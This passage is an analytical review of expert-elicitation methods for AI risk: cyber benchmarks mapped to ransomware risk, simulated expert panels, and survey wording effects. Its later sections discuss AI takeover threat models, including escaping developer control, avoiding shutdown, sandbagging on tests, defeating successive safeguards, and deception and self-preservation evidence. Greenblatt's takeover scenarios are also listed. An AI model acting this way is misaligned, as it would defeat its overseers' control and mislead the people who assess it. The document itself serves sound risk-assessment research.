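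The researchers then tie each parameter to a test of AI. They want a test that is relevant to the parameter, that current AI is far from mastering, and whose tasks they can rank by difficulty. One of the two tests they use is Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges, which they can rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. The other is BountyBench, built from 40 real software vulnerabilities.

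For each parameter, experts see about five tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they assume it is the hardest one an AI can solve more than nine times in ten, then estimate the parameter for attackers with full access to that AI. They give and revise their estimates under the IDEA protocol.

### One step of an attack at five levels of AI

The method grew out of a pilot described in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). The pilot was a two-hour online workshop about a single step of an attack, in which a cybercrime group that has tricked its way into a large American company tries to develop and install malware there. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

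The workshop split the experts into two groups, which discussed the tasks separately. The table shows each group's average revised estimate, calculated from the individual answers that Murray and colleagues published.

| Hardest Cybench task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 27% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 28% |
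| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Both groups thought that an AI able to solve only the easiest task would barely help. For the hardest task, their estimates were 34 percentage points apart. The average of all the answers was about 58%, but no individual's answer was between 38% and 70%.

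Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skill, so an AI that can solve hard technical problems would help them a lot. Group B reasoned that the test challenges were isolated puzzles, whereas real malware has to deal with many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI. Both groups had the same information about what the AI could do but disagreed about what it meant outside the test. Murray and colleagues call this the inference gap and argue that building more hacking puzzles would not close it. They recommend tests closer to the real activity, such as uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI.

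The discussion may have widened the gap between the groups. On the four-hour task, one member of Group A first answered 40%, then moved to 55% after colleagues had answered 55% and 60%. On the last task, a member of Group B wrote that the discussion had persuaded them to think more about how realistic the challenge was and less about how hard it was. Either person might have given a different final estimate in the other group.

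The disagreement also affects where a capability threshold would fall. Suppose a regulator decides that no AI should raise the criminals' chance of success at this step above 50%. By Group A's estimates, an AI exceeds that limit when it can solve the four-hour task. The average of all the answers is 48% for that task, so by that measure an AI exceeds the limit only when it can solve the next task. By Group B's estimates, even an AI that can solve the hardest task is well under the limit.

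Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after the first hour, and the researchers excluded two more who had misunderstood the question. That left five people to produce these numbers for the three hardest tasks, only two of them in Group B.

For each task, the experts had seven and a half minutes to read the material and make an estimate, then five to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Because the tasks always came in order of difficulty, some felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Several asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve a task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that the experts were working from different assumptions. The later methodology's rule of nine successes in ten settles the last of these questions.

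The time a human team needed for a task is also an imperfect guide to danger. Group A's average fell slightly between the second and third tasks, although the third took people three times as long. One member thought the third task was more tedious than creative, and that the earlier one was better evidence of whether an AI could help with malware.

### Fifty estimates per expert

In the larger study, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to work through the ransomware scenario. The scenario has ten parameters that depend on the AI's ability. Each expert estimated all ten at five ability levels, giving 50 best guesses with ranges and reasons, and then revised them after a workshop led by superforecasters. The researchers left out stages where the attacker has at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

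The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities. As the tasks became harder, they disagreed more about quantities but about as much as before about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit.

Some answers suggest that the workload was too heavy. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline provided and gave a figure a third as high. Another gave the same estimate for all five tasks. The researchers also checked whether experts were less certain when their estimates were far from the rest of the group's, as they arguably should be. The correlation between the width of an expert's range and the estimate's distance from the group's average was 0.38 on average, but it varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

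To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every parameter from that expert's ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. All the values in a run come from the same expert because someone who expects many more gangs may also expect each of them to do better. The average of all the runs is the arithmetic mean of the experts' expected losses, which is sensitive to the most worried expert's estimates. In this panel's results, the average was higher than at least three quarters of the runs.

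Sometimes a test has very little connection to the parameter that experts estimate from it. Neither test involves negotiating a ransom, so the researchers used Cybench, partly because some of its tasks involve cryptography and better encryption might put more pressure on victims. They acknowledge that ransom size may have little to do with either test. The calculation uses the experts' ransom estimates like any others, and the final figure does not show that one of its factors had almost no evidence behind it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions at this stage.

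### Epidemics after a virology test

A panel can also skip the chain of steps and estimate the final harm directly, assuming AI has passed a particular test. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about epidemics that people cause, deliberately or by accident. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI matched a team of top virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems.

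Most of the experts did not expect this before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, had already done it when the study came out that summer. The median expert's figures therefore implied an annual risk five times the baseline, unless safeguards reduced it. The panel thought safeguards could remove most of the increase. With protections on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders, the median estimate fell to 0.4%.

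This is a good argument for asking conditional questions, because the experts' estimate of what the result would mean was usable the day the result arrived, even though they were badly wrong about the date. It is less clear whether they would have stood by that estimate. They may have had a later and generally stronger AI in mind, and after seeing o3 pass, they might have concluded that the test was easier than it looked.

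Experts using a virology test score must still judge how much good answers would help a terrorist with poor laboratory skills. Murray and colleagues describe a design by Luca Righetti that starts instead from an uplift study result, such as AI adding 10 percentage points to the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a virus as complex as influenza. He then estimates how much this would raise the chance that a lone terrorist causes an epidemic. This design requires fewer steps of inference, but the trial is much more expensive than a written test, and its result applies only to the AI models people used in it.

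### Panels made of language models

*Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) replaces the human panel with language models because recruiting experts is slow. It cites an estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months. Several copies of a model (five in the experiments) answer a defined question using the same evidence but different professional personas. Each gives an estimate, a plausible range and its reasons. Another copy acts as the mediator and summarises the answers without saying who gave them, and the panel then revises its answers.

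Nobody can check an estimate of a hypothetical attack, so Lorenz and Fritz tested the panels on known scores. They hid one AI agent's score on a cybersecurity test, showed the panel the other agents' scores, and asked it to estimate the missing one. On the three tests the researchers tried, estimates from panels running on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for guessing the average of the other agents' scores.

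When the panel didn't know which agents or which test the scores belonged to, the correlation fell to −0.22 on Cybench and −0.40 on CyberGym, another of the tests. (A negative result is natural for a panel that guesses near the average, because hiding a high score lowers the average of the remaining scores.) Giving the panel the agents' names restored nearly all of its skill, but describing the test made little difference. The panel was evidently relying on knowledge of which AI models are stronger than others. That knowledge is useful, but it has little to do with how much a stronger AI would help a ransomware gang.

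These results have other limits as evidence about dangerous capabilities. The panels gave their estimates in a single round, so the test didn't cover the feedback and revision of a Delphi study. On CyberGym, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Setting a threshold in advance likewise requires a panel to judge an AI more capable than any that exists. The models' plausible ranges were also unreliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test.

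Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies with simulated panels: the malware pilot, the ransomware study, and a 2019 elicitation on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level. The simulated panels agreed with the human ones on most quantities. They differed most on projections into the distant future and on counts with no upper limit, where the human experts were also least certain. One persistent gap in the ransomware study came from unclear wording about what the experts should assume, and it closed when the researchers clarified the wording and ran the simulated panel again. The rerun was cheap, while a human panel would rarely get the chance to redo its estimates.

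Murray and colleagues had less encouraging results. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five cybersecurity personas and compared its estimates with those of their nine human experts. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the estimates together, these differences compound, and the human panel's estimate of the increase in risk was in some cases more than ten times higher. This matters for the rest of the study because simulated experts supplied the estimates for the other eight scenarios, with one human expert checking for implausible values.

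In two of those scenarios, giving attackers the best AI of autumn 2025 seemed to reduce the risk. The simulated experts argued that AI tools make mistakes and would slow skilled attackers down. But part of the reduction was an accident of how they stated their uncertainty. For quantities, the method calculates an average as

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

where the lowest and highest are absolute limits. In an invented example, the baseline number of gangs is most likely 10 but could be anything from 1 to 100, which gives a mean of 23.5. A simulated expert who thinks AI changes nothing, but gives a range of 5 to 20 around the same 10, lowers the mean to 10.8. The estimated risk falls by more than half although nobody has said that there will be fewer gangs.

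### When the AI is the attacker

Murray and colleagues believe their method will extend to loss of control, because those scenarios also have an actor, a series of steps and a measurable harm. The series of steps does seem to carry over. An AI that took over would probably have to escape its developer's control, gather money and computing power, and avoid shutdown, and experts could estimate its chances at each stage. They would learn where they disagree, as the two groups did over malware.

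Ransomware gangs existed before AI could help them, so experts can start from a known rate and estimate how much AI changes it. Loss of control has no such rate because it can't happen without AI, and Murray and colleagues note that the idea of a baseline applies differently to it. A panel would have to estimate each probability without a starting rate, which is what people find hardest.

Estimating the number of attackers and attempts is an even bigger problem. Criminals want money, and investigators have some idea of how many gangs there are and how active they are. For a misaligned AI, the equivalent is its propensity to try to take over, which a test of ability can't measure. The method depends on ranking tasks by difficulty and assuming that an AI that solves one can also solve the easier ones. Tendencies can't be ranked this way, because an AI that resists shutdown in 5% of trials hasn't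 solved a harder task than one that resists in 1%. We also can't tell from either figure what the AI would do with a real chance to escape. If one expert thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the AI would try to take over and another thinks 50%, their final estimates will differ by a factor of 500 even if they agree about every later step.

Some of the abilities also have few suitable tests. Even for ordinary crime, Murray and colleagues found no test that met their requirements for social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up access. An AI that cannot act physically would presumably need to be good at it.

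An AI might do badly on tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues warn that if tests understate what an AI can do, every estimate based on them will be too low at the same time, and that this possibility would outweigh every other source of uncertainty. Suppose a panel puts the chance of takeover at 0.01% if an AI's test scores reflect its real abilities and 5% if it is hiding them. If there is a 10% chance that it is hiding them, the overall risk is about 0.51%, some fifty times the first figure. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the AI is hiding abilities, so a more careful estimate of what it could do with the abilities it has shown would hardly change the result.

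A capable AI may also adapt, as ransomware gangs do. Murray and colleagues expect to have to replace their models as criminals change tactics. But gangs change over months, while an AI might find a way around one safeguard and use what it learned on the next. Suppose an AI must get past four safeguards and has a 10% chance against each. It gets past all four 0.01% of the time if the chances are independent, but 10% of the time if whatever defeats one defeats them all. The right way to deal with this is to ask experts for the chance of getting past each safeguard, assuming the AI got past the earlier ones. To answer, though, experts need some idea of how the AI would do so.

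The methodology also has deliberate limits that matter little for ransomware but a lot for takeover. It covers about the next 12 months and favours kinds of attack that have happened before. Its ranges describe uncertainty about the average outcome, so it probably underestimates risks that come mostly from rare disasters. Murray and colleagues recommend modelling those risks separately.

People who do this work generally seem to think their work on loss of control is unfinished. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, several of whom have worked on the SaferAI studies. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and only some parts of loss of control. Jackson and colleagues hope to adapt methods from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can mostly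 list in advance the ways a system might fail. An AI working in an open-ended environment can fail in ways nobody listed, and its output can hide the failure. They also point out that existing cybersecurity methods were built around human attackers with fairly stable habits, and don't account for an AI that attacks for its own ends.

They also describe the existing work on catastrophic risks as mostly qualitative, with increasingly detailed scenarios but little basis for comparing them or giving them probabilities. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers should use "state of the art" risk modelling, but according to Jackson and colleagues there is no agreement on what that is. A company could probably present a very rough estimate of its loss-of-control risk and claim to have met the standard.

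### Rating the evidence instead

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* evaluates 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation, without estimating probabilities. Three reviewers independently judged whether each study measured the property it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Each rating followed the majority view.

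If a study failed on any of the three, the property was rated "speculative" at best. Studies that mostly called for caution led to a rating of "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible", depending on what they had found. Only mostly sound studies could lead to "highly plausible" or "highly implausible". Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible. Strategic deception had the most evidence, with seven assessments.

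One exception was autonomous replication, which the reviewers rated as speculative because the only two studies had conflicting results. This is largely the ability that the Forecasting Research Institute's skeptics said would multiply their estimate of the risk of catastrophe by ten, and it was the finding that mattered most to them. Three years later, the evidence on it was among the thinnest.

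The other exception was situational awareness, rated weakly implausible. Stricter scoring would have made it highly implausible, and more generous scoring possibly weakly plausible. Rating evidence therefore also takes judgement, since this result depended on where three people drew the line between a flaw and a serious flaw. But readers can look up the same studies and dispute specific flaws, which they can't do with an expert's estimate of 5%.

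A rating does not measure how likely a property is, and the reviewers did not work out how the eight properties would combine. An AI that deceives its developers and can also copy itself is presumably much more dangerous than two systems with one ability each. Risk models are designed to handle such combinations, so the two approaches could be useful together. A panel could consult the ratings and give wider ranges for the steps with the weakest evidence, which might have helped with the ransom negotiations.

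The reviewers covered systems available up to mid-2025, so better studies of newer AI may change some of the ratings. None of the 19 studies scored well on whether its results would hold in the real world. For the most dangerous properties, the reviewers doubt that any responsible study could score well on this, because researchers would have to let an AI try to escape under realistic conditions.

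## How much do definitions and wording change the answers?

In the malware pilot, experts who read the same material worked from different assumptions. In the adversarial collaboration, the same question about warning shots got very different answers after ten minutes and after an hour. The best evidence on how much phrasing matters comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which the research group AI Impacts gives different wordings of a question to randomly chosen groups.

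*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 edition of a survey, answered by 2,778 researchers who had published at one of six leading AI venues. The questions were about dates and probabilities, so the results can't supply a capability threshold, but they show how unstable one might be.

### Every task or every occupation

Grace and colleagues described human-level AI in two ways. High-level machine intelligence exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation of labour exists when unaided machines can do the same for every occupation. For both, the researchers asked respondents to consider what is feasible, not what companies would adopt, and to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, as in serving on a jury.

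Grace and colleagues' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every task (high-level machine intelligence), but in 2116 for machines that can do every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, so these are the years when the respondents' average probability reaches 50%, not the median respondent's dates.

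The gap has appeared in all four editions.

| Year of survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2024 figures come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. About 10% of the people invited responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The organisers think the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues where the survey finds its participants.

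Neither Grace and colleagues nor the organisers of the newest edition know what causes the gap. Grace and colleagues suggested several possible causes in their account of the 2023 survey. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so someone who expects a disaster might give a later date for occupations. Just before the question about occupations, respondents had also estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. Trial runs of the questions suggested that some people might also think of physical work only when asked about occupations, or might take "automatable" to mean that companies had really replaced the workers. Grace, Sandkühler and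 colleagues left these two misreadings out of the peer-reviewed version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, published in 2025.

Question order seems more likely than the remark about disruption to explain a difference of decades, since presumably few researchers expect science to stop for that long. In the 2016 survey, respondents thought AI research would take about 80 years to automate, longer than any other job or task on the list. The blog Slate Star Codex suggested that they understood how hard their own work is and imagined other people's work in less detail. In the 2023 survey, which fits this idea, respondents naming a job likely to be among the last automated most often chose computer and mathematical work (91 answers), ahead of science (77) and healthcare (56).

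Describing an AI as able to do "every occupation" rather than "every task" could move a capability threshold in either direction. If experts picture a more capable AI when they read "every occupation", they should think it more dangerous. A hypothetical expert might put the risk of takeover at 0.8% for an AI that can do every task and at 2% for one that can do every occupation. With a risk limit of 1%, her threshold would fall between two descriptions of what is arguably the same AI. But if thinking about particular jobs mainly reminds people of obstacles, it might also remind them of obstacles to takeover, and the occupation wording would then produce the lower risk estimate.

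Using both wordings revealed the discrepancy but didn't show which answer to trust. For a third estimate, Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had come since they started working in it, then projected that rate forward. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 for every occupation. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because one area of AI should reach human level before AI as a whole does.

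Neither milestone is necessarily a threshold for catastrophe. A reader of AI Impacts' announcement of the 2023 results objected that AI could kill everyone before machines reached either one, so the dates are little help in judging how close the danger is. Someone who agrees would need a scale made of more specific abilities.

### Strict and loose definitions of general AI

LEAP's 2050 date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on a demanding definition. In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

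The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens. A person who held both views would see only a 40% chance by 2050 and would not reach 50% until the late 2050s. A footnote in FRI's post also summarises the milestone as AI beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. The best person in a field is a much higher bar than the 90th percentile, so the footnote could mislead readers about the capability level the milestone describes.

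The LEAP definition is in some ways easier to meet than high-level machine intelligence. It excludes physical work, allows failure at a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, and allows the AI to cost more than a person. Yet its date is later than 2042, the most recent estimate for machines that can do every task. Other parts of the definition are harder to meet, since the system must be on sale, beat top professionals and convince most of the panel. The panel also includes economists and policy specialists, unlike the researchers' survey. Nobody has put both questions to the same group, so the effect of the definition can't be separated from the effect of the sample.

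A looser definition can make the same term describe something that already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026, according to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech. Cybernews defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. About 22% of the researchers thought it had arrived, and another 44% expected it within five years. 26% thought AI could already improve itself by helping to build better versions that continue the process with little human help. The sample is small, but 22% is a large share given that the median LEAP expert expects a milestone of the same name in 2050.

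Older surveys have the same problem. Around 2012, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about AI that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, and the median answer was 2040. Slate Star Codex compared this with the 2016 survey's date for AI that could do every task, which it gave as 2062. Some of the difference comes from who answered, because Müller and Bostrom's sample included people from a conference on general AI. The leading AI researchers in their sample gave 2050, nearly halfway between the two dates.

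If a company promised to stop training "before AGI", these definitions would put its threshold anywhere from a level it may already have passed to one it might not reach for decades. FRI's percentages and price limit make the level clearer, but people still have to judge whether a system meets them.

### What counts as a takeover

The outcome is harder to define than the capability level. The adversarial collaboration counted only extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of the population or the economy as an existential catastrophe. When FRI summarised the results online, Ryan Greenblatt, one of McLean's interviewees, replied that this definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He thought the economy would grow enormously. He also thought whoever was in power would keep some people around, and saw no reason for the population to fall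 below a million.

Greenblatt gave examples of takeovers that the definition leaves out:

- AIs kill hundreds of millions or billions of people as they seize power, then leave the survivors a billionth of all resources or less. That could still support a very large population.
- AIs gain control of an AI company and then of a powerful country, and steadily gain influence. They never have a good reason to kill large numbers of people.
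- AIs negotiate legal rights, respect most property and come to own nearly everything through their work.
- AIs keep people alive but force them to do things they never agreed to.
- AIs kill nearly everyone, preserve the means to restore the population and later give humanity a moderate share of resources.

He recognised that some people would not mind the two peaceful versions much, since everyone alive might live a full life in reasonable comfort. He still counted them as existential catastrophes because humanity would lose control of its long-term future.

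Rosenberg and colleagues first wanted a definition closer to the philosopher Toby Ord's, which includes an unrecoverable dystopia and the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. They consulted experts but found no satisfactory way to decide whether either had happened. Their advisers from the concerned side thought extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk.

That choice left out outcomes that many people in the debate fear most. The numbers help by making it clear what forecasters should imagine, but nobody will ever score their forecasts of a collapse, because a collapse has to last a million years to count.

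FRI's separate question about when AI would displace humans, which produced the dates 2045 and 2450, has the opposite fault. Greenblatt asked whether it covered people who choose to follow AI advisers that faithfully represent them, people who gradually turn themselves into AIs, and AI successors that people carefully choose. FRI agreed that the first case counted and that the wording was unclear about people merging with AI. A forecaster could therefore give an early date either because she expects a disaster or because she expects things to go well.

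Greenblatt proposed asking whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture people if they wanted to. FRI thought this was a helpful direction, and Greenblatt added the condition that the AIs must be either successors nobody intended or successors so badly aligned that the people who appointed them would regret it. He regretted how complicated the definition had to be. His main test concerns what the AIs could do, so AIs that never harmed anybody could meet it, while the added condition concerns their aims.

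The definitions in the studies so far would treat a takeover that left most people alive but powerless quite differently.

| Study | What experts estimated the chance of | Would it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Probably, as intangible harm |
| LEAP's ninth wave | AI killing more than 10% of the world's population over five years | No |
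| Rosenberg and colleagues | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse | No |
| McCaslin and colleagues | A world population below 5,000 | No |
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Yes |

A narrower definition of the outcome raises the capability threshold. Suppose an expert who agrees with Greenblatt puts the chance of takeover at 3% for an AI that can do month-long research projects, and a quarter of that chance meets FRI's definition of existential catastrophe. She would report 0.75% for existential catastrophe. With a limit of 1%, the AI has passed the threshold for takeover but not for existential catastrophe.

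The share of takeovers that meet a definition could also change with the AI's ability. In the scenario of gradual takeover through a powerful country, Greenblatt suggested that the AIs might spare people at first because they still had human allies and could not risk offending them. An AI only just capable of takeover would presumably rely on people more than a far stronger one. A definition that requires extinction may therefore leave out most of the risk at the lowest dangerous capability levels, which a threshold is meant to identify.

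As a check, FRI also asked for the probability that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The median skeptic said 1%, compared with 0.12% for existential catastrophe, and the median concerned participant said 32%, compared with 20%. The skeptics' median was about eight times as high under the new definition, while the concerned group's was only 1.6 times as high. If the question was about deaths caused by AI, as the context suggests, the upper bound on the skeptics' risk given powerful AI rises from 0.13% to 1.1%, just above a 1% limit.

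In the small amount of data FRI collected, changing the outcome did not much alter which questions participants saw as good cruxes. People may find it easier to agree on what evidence to look for than on how bad the outcome must be.

Journalists also leave out definitions when they report the results. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 10% chance that AI could kill everyone, possibly within a decade. It then presents the Delphi study's 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as less alarming. The percentages are the same, but a million deaths, roughly one eight-thousandth of the world's population, would be enough to count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study.

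### A year for a probability, or a probability for a year

The format of a question can affect the answers even when its definitions are identical. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned respondents to one of two formats. The fixed-probability group estimated the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The fixed-year group estimated the probability that it would happen within certain periods, which were 10, 20 and 40 years for high-level machine intelligence.

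The fixed-probability group's answers implied a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while the fixed-year group's answers implied 34 years. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift in the combined forecast between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. The fixed-year format also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally.

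Researchers who want a capability threshold face the same choice. They can ask for the lowest level at which the risk of takeover passes 1%, which is like fixing the probability, or for the risk at each of several levels, which is like fixing the years. If experts on takeover behave like the respondents in this survey, fixing the probability will produce a lower threshold. One possible reason is that people infer from a list of options what range is normal. Someone who sees levels from day-long to year-long projects may assume that the danger starts somewhere in the middle. Nobody has run this experiment with capability levels, so the comparison is only an analogy.

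Randomly splitting the sample to compare question formats works with thousands of researchers, but a Delphi panel of ten is too small. Its members could instead answer in both formats and then discuss any contradictions.

Numerical questions can also confuse people with technical training. In the 2023 survey, 196 participants gave an event a lower probability of happening by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. Some typed a calendar year where the question asked for a number of years. Grace and colleagues removed the impossible answers and corrected the obvious slips.

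### Naming the cause of a catastrophe

Grace and colleagues also asked each participant one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What would cause it | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
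| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Extinction caused by losing control of advanced AI is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet respondents' mean and median estimates were higher for the loss-of-control question. No respondent saw both questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The two means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, and the same pattern appeared in the 2022 survey, which had smaller groups.

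A likely reason is that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to imagine. When a question asks about AI in general, people have to think of the possible causes themselves, and some will miss a few. If the same happened on a panel, naming a misalignment scenario would raise its risk estimates and lower the threshold. If the panel's members answered like the median respondents here, their estimates would exceed a 5% limit when the question mentions loss of control, but not when it mentions AI advances in general.

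A different question format produced an even lower average. Nearly all participants also divided 100 percentage points among five kinds of long-run impact from high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave an average of 9% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", though the median was again 5%. This average should, if anything, have been higher than the 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, because participants were told to assume that the AI would exist and could count other disasters as extremely bad. Perhaps people assign less probability to disaster when they also have to leave room for good outcomes. The experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues also divided 100 points, so their figures may not be comparable with answers to a single direct question.

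Grace and colleagues were less concerned by these differences, calling the answers "mostly consistent" because the medians were all 5% or 10%. That fairly describes a typical researcher's view of AI risk in general, but the differences matter more to someone setting a threshold, because a twofold difference can put a capability level on the other side of the limit. The answers also change over time. The median for AI advances in general rose to 10% in the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio.

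People's answers also depend on whether they judge an argument or an event. The median respondent in 2023 gave about even odds that the argument for an intelligence explosion is "broadly correct". The argument is that once AI does nearly all research and development, technological progress could become more than ten times faster in under five years. But the median probability of such explosive progress within two years of high-level machine intelligence was only 20%, rising to 80% within 30 years. The different time periods explain part of this gap. A Slate Star Codex post noted a similar contrast in the 2016 results and suggested that researchers may find the argument sound without expecting the event. A panel would probably accept a lower AI capability level if asked whether a takeover scenario makes sense at that level than if asked how likely the scenario is.

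Some changes in wording have no detectable effect. One question asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and half the respondents saw an extra example about reducing bias in AI. The difference between their answers and everyone else's was well within what chance would produce.

### Forecasting a panel's verdict

One dispute about wording has led to a published correction. In LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, FRI described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. The rapid scenario included AI that writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario at the end of 2030 as the best match for the general level of AI progress.

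FRI first reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Readers on an online forum objected that these figures are forecasts of how a vote will split, not probabilities of each scenario. For example, a pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be nearly certain that the candidate will win.

A panellist might think rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it by mistake if it doesn't. The average vote share she expects is then 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 10, or 26%, but the most likely share is 10%. If she misreads the question and gives her own probability, she will answer 20%. FRI scores answers by squared error, which rewards the average, but few people filling in a long survey will work that out. One superforecaster on the panel later said he had answered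 the wrong question.

FRI accepted the objection and changed the wording in its report and its online announcement. The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. FRI could not correct the answers, because nobody knows how many respondents had understood what they were estimating.

The critics also complained that the original report left out the words "best matching", so readers could think that 28% was the chance of the slow scenario itself, when it also covered any future that fell short of it. They objected, too, that the slow scenario was demanding. It included AI that could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could load a dishwasher in some homes. One critic thought this had less than a one in 1,000 chance of happening by 2030,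 but a co-author of the report replied that some respondents thought it had already happened. This disagreement is a bad sign for any scale that defines capability levels by examples.

FRI asked about a vote because someone can check in 2030 how the panel voted, which lets FRI reward accurate forecasters. If it had simply asked how likely rapid progress was, people might still disagree in 2030 about whether it had happened. A critic suggested asking separately for the expert's own probability of each scenario, the chance that the panel will choose it, and how many panellists would agree if it came true. Separate questions would show whether an expert doubts the technology or the panel, but they would lengthen an already long survey, and no published study seems to have tried them.

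Researchers often let a panel decide whether AI has reached a level, as in the METR pilot and LEAP's definition of general AI. An expert who expects the panel to recognise a level two years late will imagine an AI two years more advanced when she estimates the risk at that level. Her estimate will be higher, and the threshold it implies will be lower, than if she had pictured the AI when it first met the description.

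### Percentages and odds

The scale on which people give their answers has the largest known effect. In a 2023 experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates to estimate the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", with examples of unlikely events such as being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

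The experiment changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could plausibly be responsible. On a percentage scale, 1% feels very small, and someone who thinks the risk is tiny may not want to type a row of zeros. The examples show people how rare some events are, but they may also suggest that extinction is similarly rare.

Grace and colleagues cite the experiment as a warning about their own survey, in which people also answered in percentages. They thought researchers' expertise and mathematical training might reduce the effect. They also noted that people who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, so they doubted that examples of rare events would push these people's answers radically lower. That is weak evidence, since people who already worry about AI probably think about it more.

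An effect this large would make a threshold meaningless. With a limit of 1%, a panel that answered like the first group would find that AI is already too dangerous at the level in question. A panel that answered like the second group would have to raise its estimate by a factor of 150,000 to reach the limit, and might not do so for any AI it could imagine.

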